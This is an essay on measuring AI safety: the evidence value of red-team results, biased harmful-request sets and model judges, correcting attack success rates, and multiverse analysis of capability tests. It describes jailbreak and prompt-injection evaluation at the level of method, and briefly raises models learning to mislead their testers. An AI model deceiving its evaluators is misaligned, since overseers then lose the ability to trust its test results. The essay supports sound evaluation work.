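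Finding one harmful reply in 520 would multiply the odds that the true rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than half that by 1.54, which is somewhat stronger evidence than finding none would be. If the two candidate rates are instead 1 in 100 and half that, a single harmful reply favours the lower rate, because the tester would expect about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one.

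The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the attack success rate is 1 in 100 or half that. A clean result then has to cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100, which would take 915 independent prompts. If the higher rate were 1 in 1,000, it would take 9,204 prompts, and if it were 1 in 10,000, it would take 92,097. For very rare and very serious harms, collecting more prompts of the same kind soon becomes impractical.

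These calculations apply poorly to human red teaming, where an expert uses each reply to decide what to try next. The whole campaign is one trial, however many messages it contains, so it would be wrong to apply the rule of three to Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests and report an upper limit of 0.05%. The software developer Willison (2026) made a related point about another test, writing that some 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

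A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if the red team breaks unsafe models much more often than safe ones. Suppose it would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. It would then fail against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same evidence would take about 4,400 results with no harmful response, if an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one to 1 in 2,000. If the red team would also break 85% of safe models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third.

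A high success rate therefore does not by itself make an attack a good safety test. The tester also needs to know how often the attack succeeds against acceptably safe models, which is hard to measure because somebody has to decide which models those are. Its success rate against an unsafe model is easier to measure, because the red team can attack a model with a known weakness without being told where the weakness is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this success rate.

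## Harmful requests, harmful answers and the judges that label them

An attack success rate depends not only on the attack but also on which requests the tester includes as harmful and how the judge (a person, rule or model) labels each answer as harmful or harmless. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 supposedly harmful requests, but 40 of them are innocent questions that only sound risky. The model helps with all 40 of those and with 6 of the 60 harmful requests. If the judge counts any helpful answer as a successful attack, the tester will report a success rate of 46%, although the model helped with only 10% of the harmful requests.

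### Which requests count as harmful

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests they had written, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering many of these requests would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading. In the adult content category, for example, one request asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content.

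They checked each of the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Most of the ten are questions about whether the model can do something, and they leave out the details it would need. When Llama 3 got a request for campaign materials aimed at demographic groups, it offered to help, asked for more information, and responded as if the user were planning a marketing campaign. It refused the request about targeting undecided voters, which was the one clear violation.

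Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate of any category, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The category has ten requests, so the one clear violation can account for at most 10 percentage points of that rate. The borderline cases are arguable, since OpenAI's policy also banned "facilitating" political campaigning, and a strict reader could apply that to general advice. But a tester who takes the strict reading should say so, because most of the result depends on it.

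*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) recommends using only requests that most or all developers would consider harmful. AdvBench aims for this but still includes questions about drugs that are illegal in only some countries. A narrower set of requests makes comparisons between companies fairer, but it cannot test whether a model follows its own developer's stricter rules.

The usual test sets are also small, with 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only 40 to 159 of them, sometimes without explaining how they chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Comparing categories is harder still, because nobody has matched the difficulty of their requests. A model may look weak on adult content and strong on hate speech only because the adult content requests were milder.

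### Human raters, keyword rules and model judges

Testers usually treat human labels as the standard for checking the other methods, but human raters need a definition of harm too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), raters scored answers from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 (partial help with significant caveats) or higher counted as harmful. Raters were asked to judge whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so a useless recipe for a weapon could count as harmful. Raters who considered only practical danger would label many of the same answers differently.

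Keyword rules are the cheapest method. A typical rule counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The rule always gives the same label to the same answer, but it misses harmful answers that include an apology and wrongly flags refusals in unusual words.

Model judges read the whole answer. Some are classifiers that researchers trained to detect harm, while others are general chat models with a grading prompt. Switching from a rule to a model judge can reverse a ranking, as in these attack success rates from work by Andriushchenko and colleagues that Chouldechova and colleagues cite:

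| Model attacked | Rule-based judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 24% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 36% |

Haiku is safer than the other model according to the rule, but much less safe according to the model judge. At least one of the judges must have mislabelled a large share of Haiku's answers.

Model judges also disagree with each other. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that comes with its own classifier. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. For three general models, 81% to 94% of flagged answers were harmful, but the models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. A judge's measured rate of harmful answers equals the true rate times the share of harmful answers it catches,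 divided by the share of its flags that are correct. On these answers, the classifier would therefore overstate the true rate by 17%, and the model that caught 6% would understate it by more than 90%.

### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Let $a$ be the true share of harmful answers. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags. Correct flags make up $\text{TPR} \times a$ of all answers. The harmless answers make up $1-a$ of the total, so mistaken flags add $\text{FPR} \times (1-a)$. The expected measured rate is therefore

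$$m = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still make one look safer. In their example, half of each system's answers are harmful and the judge labels 80% of answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, which implies the following counts for 100 answers from each system:

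| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught, out of 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers flagged, out of 50 | 8 | 15 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct labels, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. With system A it mostly misses harmful answers, and with system B it mostly flags harmless ones. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference.

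Beyer and colleagues found a likely real case in an OpenAI paper that compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's (Beyer's team read these figures off a chart), a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human raters put the figures at 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, and at those rates the difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's overall findings still stand, because it also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

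False positives matter most when real harm is rare. If a system never gives a harmful answer, its measured rate of harmful answers equals the judge's false positive rate. Repeated tries make this worse, because with a false positive rate of 1% and 50 independent tries at each request, a safe system would appear to fail on 39% of requests. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack, which samples many answers to slightly altered requests, had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

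### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For system A this gives $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16) = 0.5$, and for system B $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 0.5$. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, estimating the error rates from a calibration set of human-labeled answers and adding a confidence interval.

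Some researchers recommend a simpler correction, which multiplies the measured rate by the share of flags that are correct. This removes the false positives but does not add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. It would give 38% for system A and 45% for system B. Both rates would be too low, and the systems would still look different.

The full correction is unreliable when the judge can barely tell harmful answers from harmless ones, because the denominator, $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. An error of 2 points in the measured rate becomes an error of 3.3 points in the corrected rate if the denominator is 0.6, and 20 points if it is 0.1. The corrected rate can even be negative if the judge flags a smaller share of answers than its estimated false positive rate.

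Using error rates from another system is just as dangerous. If a tester measured the judge's errors on system A and used them to correct system B's rate, the result would be $(0.60-0.16)/0.60$, or 73%. The correction would increase the overestimate from 10 percentage points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. The judges in that study labelled answers to exam questions as correct or incorrect, but the formula is the same. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

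| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates put the wrong model far ahead, with an interval that excluded the true value. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge's $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the judge's labels less weight when the judge is poor. It put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

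Correcting scores with shared error rates can mislead even when a check finds no significant difference in the judge's performance on the two models. Fiedler found no such difference on mathematics questions, and the models were almost equally accurate. The correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded the true difference.

The judge's error rates can also change with the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares judges' labels with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. On plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless did not solve the problem.

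These figures come from unusually hard cases. The researchers labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. Humans considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless), so StrongREJECT was wrong about almost four in five. The judges would probably be much more accurate on a full set of answers, but the flagged answers are the ones that determine an attack success rate.

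### What sways a model judge

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether superficial features of an answer affect a judge's decision. They asked 11 models which of two answers was safer, or whether both were equally safe, using 2,303 pairs that human experts had also compared.

In one experiment, they took a single answer and paired it with a copy that began with an apology. For instance, the copy might say that a chatbot could not respond to the request and then provide the requested conspiracy theories anyway. The right verdict is a tie. In a more realistic experiment, they used answers from two different models, added the apology to all of one model's answers, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. They also swapped the order of the answers. The table shows five of the judges:

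| Judge | Agreement with humans | Net preference for the apology in identical answers | Change in win rate from the apology | Change in win rate from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97% | +15 | −4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67% | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66% | +6 | +18 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2% | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | 62% | −49% | −8 | 0 |

(In the last column, a positive number means that the judge favours the answer it reads first.)

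GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer. The effect was much smaller when the answers came from different models, presumably because there were real differences to judge, but a 15-point effect could still decide a close comparison. The apology affected Command R Plus least, but that model agreed with humans less often than most of the other judges, so a tester who chose a judge only by its agreement with humans would not have picked it.

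Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of three models, two of which had opposite biases about answer order. The combined verdicts were more robust than those of most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected them. Some judges also gave different verdicts when given the same question again at temperature 0. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but these changes mostly cancelled out and moved win rates by only half a point. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

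Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that giving a judge a written safety policy often has little effect. They asked 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to label requests as safe or unsafe. Average accuracy was about the same with a conventional policy as with no policy, which suggests that the judges were relying on what they had learned in training.

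Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy. One version classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and another classed even neutral information about sensitive subjects as unsafe. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same requests into classes "1" and "2" by the same criteria, the judges followed the changed policies more than twice as well, so they must have been able to apply the criteria at least partly.

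Most of the judges could also follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. They had trouble mainly when a policy conflicted with their training. They used new facts more readily. Explaining the recent slang and events mentioned in a set of English requests raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken flags, by 0.06.

For test sets like the one with the political requests, a tester could give the judge OpenAI's exact policy and still get labels based on the judge's own standard for what is unsafe. Hiding the safety framing may help, but Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead with false information.

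### Noise in the rest of the pipeline

Beyer and colleagues examined how noise enters safety tests when researchers choose requests, run the attack and label the answers. They ran GCG, the automated search method, against Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable setups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the template around the request and the precision of the model's weights. Leaving out the system prompt reduced it to 47%. In another experiment, on Llama 2, failing to account for an invisible space at the start of the model's reply cut the success rate from 91% to 63%.

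In the labelling-stage experiment, the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges scored 5,269,564 answers from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT gave lower attack success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. A constant gap would not have affected rankings, but this one differed by up to 25% between attacks and 24% between models. There were no human labels, so the experiment does not show which judge was more accurate.

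Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Small test sets make research faster and cheaper, and are good enough when an effect is large. One team needed only 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks tailored to each model succeed very often. A perfectly objective judge may be impossible because language is ambiguous. Model judges are improving, and they are the only practical option at scale. Research on image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics. If models learn to mislead their testers, researchers might do better to study the models' internals than to refine how their answers are labelled.

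The argument about large effects is sound, but it doesn't help with a difference as small as 92% against 90%. Image generation shows that a field can find better methods with poor measurements, but not that such measurements are good enough to judge whether a particular system is safe enough to release. Studying a model's internals has the same problem, because the choice of ablation baseline or search method can change those results just as much.

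### What a report should state

A report needs to give the judge's exact version, full prompt (including any policy) and cut-off so that someone else can run the same judge. StrongREJECT, for example, gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly count anything above 0.5 as harmful. Lowering the cut-off can raise the measured rate of harmful answers or leave it unchanged.

The report should also give the judge's true and false positive rates for each system tested and, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, for each attack method where that matters. Fiedler says testers should also give confidence intervals for these rates and state whether they corrected the results. The human-labelled sample must include answers the judge did not flag, because testers who check only flagged answers cannot tell how many harmful ones the judge missed.

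Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to notice a judge that fails badly, but often not enough to correct precisely for the judge's errors. If 50 of the 100 answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, the estimate of its true positive rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If only 10 are harmful, the standard error is more than 9 points. For a system that rarely gives harmful answers, testers would need to label many more answers, or oversample the answers the judge flagged and adjust the error rates accordingly.

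## Multiverse analysis and specification curves for safety claims

Many of the experiments described so far changed one choice at a time, such as the template, the ablation baseline or the judge. A real test combines all of these choices, and their effects can add up or cancel out. Multiverse analysis means running and reporting every defensible specification, or a stated sample of them, instead of one. The procedure has five steps:

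1. State the estimand, and list every choice that could affect the final number.
2. Remove options that nobody could defend, near-copies of other options, and options that would change the question.
3. Cross the remaining options, and drop combinations that contradict themselves.
4. Run every specification.
5. Report all the results, with the choices behind each one.

Step 2 needs the most judgement. This is one reasonable way to sort the choices in safety research:

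| Area | Cross these | Report these separately |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Equivalent templates, graders | Number of tries, tools, version of the model |
| Circuits | Mean or resample ablation with the same reference prompts | Zero or mean ablation, heads or neurons |
| Red teaming | Paraphrases of a request, judges applying the same policy | Number of attempts, the attacker's access, the policy that defines harm |

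A tester who cares about an option in the last column can run a separate multiverse for each version of it.

### A multiverse of 120 results

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced multiverse analysis by reanalysing two studies of whether women's religious and political views change over the menstrual cycle. In the first study (275 participants), single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to predict a woman's next period, who counted as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates.

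Steegen et al. took alternatives from the original researchers' other papers where they could, which made it hard for the researchers to call them unreasonable. The alternatives were five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to predict the next period, three definitions of "single", three rules about cycle length and two about uncertain dates. Crossing them gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for example because they used a woman's own estimate of her cycle length for one step and a calculated length for another. Of the remaining 120, 7 (6%) gave a significant result, close to the 5% that chance alone would produce on average.

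The second study had 502 participants and 210 usable combinations, of which 42% gave a significant result for religiosity, 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting and 57% for donations. Steegen et al. compared results across choices and found that much depended on the definition of "single". One answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe either a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have reduced the two multiverses from 120 and 210 combinations to 40 and 70. A multiverse analysis can therefore show researchers which measurement to improve, as well as how fragile a result is.

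### Specification curves and the joint test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, the psychologists who ran the 2011 simulation of false positives, developed a similar method in *Specification Curve* (2015), with a plot and a significance test. The plot shows the results of all specifications from lowest to highest, and dots below each result mark the choices that produced it. A reader can see whether, say, all the high results come from one way of handling outliers.

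Their main example is a paper reporting that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take these storms less seriously. The journal later published four letters proposing analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and 99% were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant.

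All the specifications use the same storms, so the 99% is weaker evidence than it looks. If storms with feminine names were deadlier by chance, nearly every specification would show it. To find out how often chance produces such a pattern, the psychologists shuffled the names among the storms, which removed any real link between names and deaths. They ran all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data, and repeated the shuffle and the analysis 500 times.

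| Summary of the curve | Real data | p-value from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 1.63 extra deaths | 0.459 |
| Results in the predicted direction | 1,704 of 1,728 | 0.156 |
| Significant results in the predicted direction | 37 of 1,728 | 0.850 |

The real data look much like the shuffled data on all three measures, so they give little reason to believe in the effect. The same test supported the finding of an experiment with fictitious job applications, in which applicants with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers. The difference was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, a count that the shuffled data almost never reached (p < 0.002).

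A safety tester could adapt this test to check whether a new model is more capable than an old one. For each question, the tester would toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' results, and make the same swap in every specification. Repeating this many times shows how often a curve as favourable to the new model as the observed one would appear if the two models were interchangeable. The test does not suit a claim that one model is below a threshold, because there is no second model to swap results with.

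### Giving the same data to many analysts

A multiverse contains only the options that its designers thought of. A many-analyst study instead gives several teams the same data and question, and each team decides independently how to analyse them. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes a well-known 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the differences.

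However, some of the teams were answering different questions. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, cites a reanalysis in which the spread shrank greatly once it included only analyses that plausibly had the same estimand. The full spread still shows what can happen when a question is loosely worded. A regulator who asks several laboratories whether a model "helps with cyber attacks" should expect a similar problem.

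### Multiverses of experiments on language models

Experiments on language models are easy to rerun with changes, so researchers can vary the experiment itself as well as the analysis. Vaccaro's study of anchoring crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On the study's anchoring index, 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

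Much of that spread may reflect real differences instead of arbitrary choices. One model can be more prone to anchoring than another, and an extreme anchor can work differently from a moderate one. If the researcher fixes the model, the question, and the distance and presentation of the anchor, only six specifications remain (three system prompts times two outlier rules). The 2,430 specifications therefore contain 405 smaller multiverses, each with a narrower question, and the full spread exaggerates the uncertainty about any one of these questions. Vaccaro presents the study as an illustration and takes no position on whether models show anchoring.

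*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied models used to label texts, a role closer to that of the judge in a safety test. Social scientists now often ask a model to label texts, for example as left-wing or right-wing, and then run statistical tests on the labels. The paper repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models and several prompts. It used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, and compared each conclusion with the one reached using the original reference labels.

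They define two quantities. Let $\Phi$ be the set of reasonable configurations, $\hat\theta(\varphi)$ the conclusion from configuration $\varphi$, and $\theta^*$ the true conclusion. The risk of an accidental error is the chance that a randomly chosen configuration gives the wrong conclusion:

$$\Pr_{\varphi \sim \Phi}\big[\hat\theta(\varphi) \neq \theta^*\big]$$

The risk of reaching a wrong conclusion by accident was about 31% for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. Deliberate manipulation is feasible if at least one configuration in $\Phi$ gives the wrong conclusion that the researcher wants, and it was almost always feasible. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. For hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination hid the effect in 98.1% of cases, and at least one made it significant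 in the wrong direction in 68.3%.

Part of the 31% comes from classifying every result as "significant" or "not significant". When a p-value was near 0.05, the error rate approached 70%, because a few changed labels could change the conclusion. A safety threshold creates the same problem for a model that scores close to it. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain, compared with 21% for the task. Prompts can therefore have little effect on average and still let a determined researcher get the desired result.

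The false-positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

Choices matter just as much when models stand in for survey participants. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 real people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways. The configurations differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning setting, how much information it received about each person, and whether it received the questions one at a time. Configurations that ranked the participants well often did badly at reproducing the spread of their answers, so no single configuration was best.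 In a second study, Cummins repeated a published simulation with 66 alternative configurations. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have called the method a failure or a success depending on the configuration.

### A design for a dangerous-capability test

Suppose a company wants to estimate what share of 300 laboratory questions its model can answer for somebody who gets past its refusals. This estimand rules out counting refusals as wrong answers. The model writes each answer in its own words, and the company's cut-off is the experts' average of 50%.

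The company settles on these options. The last column gives invented effects on the score, relative to a central value of 46%:

| Choice | Options | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A, B or C, all with the same meaning | −4, 0, +4 |
| System prompt | Two wordings of a statement that the research is authorised | −2, +2 |
| Temperature | 0, 0.5 or 1 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Refusals | Drop them, or fill in the model's average on the same topic | +1.5, −1.5 |
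| Grader | A strict or a lenient model | −3, +3 |

There are 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 specifications. If the effects are additive, the scores run from 34.5% to 57.5%, with a median of 46%. Sixteen of the scores (22%) are above the cut-off. A company that ran only one specification would most likely report that its model scored below the experts' average, but would have a roughly one in five chance of reporting the opposite.

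Of the 16 high scores, 12 come from template C, four from template B and none from template A. Fourteen of the 16 come from the lenient grader. The company can check which grader is right by having experts label a sample of the answers. If the strict grader is right, the company can drop the lenient one, and only 2 of the remaining 36 specifications are above the cut-off. If the lenient grader is right, 14 of 36 are. Rewriting the ambiguous question about relationships would have served the same purpose in the fertility studies.

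All 72 specifications use the same model version, the same tools and one try per question. A company could therefore get consistent results from a large grid in which every specification uses weak elicitation.

### Choosing a summary

The same 72 results can support different headlines:

| Summary | Value | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 46% | Comparing models, or following progress over time |
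| Worst case (highest score) | 57.5% | Deciding what safeguards a model needs |
| Share above the cut-off | 22% | Checking whether a verdict depends on the tester's choices |

The median describes a typical specification, and one odd template hardly affects it, so it is good for comparing models if each model gets the same grid. It is a poor basis for decisions about safeguards, because an attacker does not have to use a typical prompt.

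The main argument for using the worst case is that an attacker can look for the prompt that works best. But an attacker controls only the template, system prompt and temperature, which affect what the model writes. The grader and the refusal rule affect only how the tester scores it. In the example, the attacker's best options give an average score of 53% across the four ways of scoring the replies. The worst case is 4.5 points higher because of generous scoring. A company deciding on safeguards should take the highest score over the attacker's choices and use its most accurate scoring method.

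Selection inflates the worst case, just as it inflates the best of several noisy results. If all 72 specifications had a true score of 46% and independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score would average about 49.6%. In a real grid, some specifications share the same replies, so their errors are correlated and the excess would be smaller. Testers can remove most of it by rerunning the few highest-scoring specifications on new questions.

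The share above the cut-off, 22%, is the chance that a tester who picked one of these 72 specifications at random would report that the model is more capable than the experts. It is easy to mistake for the chance that the model actually is more capable. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the result most specifications agree on is the one most likely to be true.

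A majority of specifications can be wrong if they share a bias. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label 500 tweets, of which 43.0% were hateful according to the reference labels. Two models labeled 75.2% and 70.6% of the tweets hateful, and the third labeled exactly 43.0%. The median, 70.6%, is 27.6 percentage points above the reference rate. The third model matched that rate partly by luck, because it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors cancelled out.

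### What the grid costs

The company can cover all 72 specifications with 18 sets of replies (3 templates × 2 system prompts × 3 temperatures), each scored in four ways, because the refusal rule and the grader apply only after the model has replied. With 300 questions, that makes 5,400 replies and 10,800 gradings, two per reply. If a reply costs two cents and a grading one cent, all 72 specifications cost $216, compared with $9 for one.

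Other kinds of test can take much more time or money. If one of the graders is a human expert who needs five minutes per answer, grading 5,400 replies takes 450 hours. Running a cyber test with 80 tasks 18 times costs $72,000 at $50 per task attempt. The cheapest of the GPT-6 Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost $17,332, so 18 runs at that price would cost about $312,000. Nobody could repeat a laboratory trial with 153 novices 18 times, but its researchers could still analyze the data under each combination of analysis choices, such as which tasks count as the main result.

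When testers can't run the full grid, they can run a random sample of it. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend this for very large grids, and Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, also accept a sample of the plausible specifications. Sampling works well for estimating the median but less well for finding the worst case. If the company collects 9 of the 18 sets of replies at random, it has only a 50% chance of including the set with the highest score.

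A hierarchical model makes better use of a sample. In its simplest form, it treats the score $y_s$ from specification $s$ as a sum of effects:

$$y_s = \mu + a_{\text{template}} + b_{\text{system}} + c_{\text{temperature}} + d_{\text{refusal}} + e_{\text{grader}} + \varepsilon_s$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\varepsilon_s$ is whatever the other terms do not explain. The model treats the templates as draws from a wider population of templates whose effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma_a$, and does the same for the other choices. It estimates $\sigma_a$ from the data and pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which reduces the influence of noise. The company can then predict the scores of specifications it has not run, and check the predictions by running the ones that look most dangerous. The predictions will fail if choices interact, for example if template C helps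 only at a temperature of 0. The tester can add terms for such interactions, but needs more runs to estimate them.

With only three templates, the estimate of $\sigma_a$ is very rough. Even without other noise, the 95% interval would run from about half to six times the observed standard deviation. The company could instead write 18 templates and use each one once, with a system prompt and temperature chosen at random. That takes the same number of replies and narrows the interval for the templates to between 0.75 and 1.5 times the observed value. A grid with every combination of a few options is easier to read, but a design with many templates gives a better idea of how a new template would change the score.

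### Objections to the grid

Multiverse analysis treats the options in the grid as equally reasonable, so a grader that mislabels a third of the answers would get as much weight as an accurate one. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers have little guidance on how to judge whether options are equally reasonable, and ask what happens if some of the supposedly arbitrary choices are not arbitrary. They sort decisions into those with principled reasons to consider the options equivalent, those with principled reasons not to, and those where the researcher is uncertain, for which they recommend treating the multiverse as exploratory.

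Steegen et al. had already accepted that some options may be better than others. They wrote that readers who can see every result can debate which options to trust, and that a choice with one clearly best option should be left out of the multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues find the three categories sensible in theory but expect uncertain cases to be common in practice. They also warn that researchers who have not registered their plans could decide which options are equivalent after seeing which result helps them.

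In safety testing, researchers can often use data to settle disagreements about analysis choices. They can compare graders with human labels, and they can ask people who have not seen the scores whether two prompt templates mean the same thing. This is an advantage over the social sciences, where researchers often disagree about which variables to control for and have no independent way to find out who is right.

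A related objection is that researchers can hide an effect by padding the grid. Suppose the company in the example adds two near-copies of template A, which has the lowest scores. The number of specifications rises from 72 to 120, but the number above the cut-off stays at 16, so their share falls from 22% to 13%. The median falls from 46% to 44.5%, although the company has learned nothing new about the model. The highest score stays at 57.5%, and the company could lower it only by leaving out specifications. Without template C, for example, it drops to 53.5%.

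Padding can also make a result look less certain than it is. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute in political science in which results varied greatly across a very large multiverse. A critic chose a clear estimand and found that many of the models made no sense for it, and that those models had caused much of the variation. A developer could similarly dismiss an alarming result as fragile by adding many specifications that were never likely to detect a danger.

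Simonsohn and colleagues try to limit padding by excluding redundant specifications. For instance, they would include an analysis that uses log(x + 1) or one that uses log(x + 1.1), but not both. Readers can also guard against padding by looking at the results for each option separately. In the padded example, half of the specifications with template C are above the cut-off, however many copies of template A the company adds.

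Analysts choose which specifications go into the grid, so two teams can build different multiverses from the same data and disagree as much as before. For example, Orben and Przybylski ran specification curves on three datasets and concluded that any association between digital technology use and teenagers' well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their decisions, ran their own specification curves on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. The second team had asked a narrower question, so both results could be correct.

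Simonsohn and colleagues concede that no method can remove the researcher's judgement, but argue that slanting a whole family of analyses unnoticed is harder than slanting one. This argument is convincing when the options are public and outsiders can add to them, but less so when a company tests an unreleased model, because nobody else can run the missing specifications. In that case, an outside evaluator could propose some of the options before the test. The company can also register the grid in advance, as Vaccaro recommends, along with the rule for combining the results.

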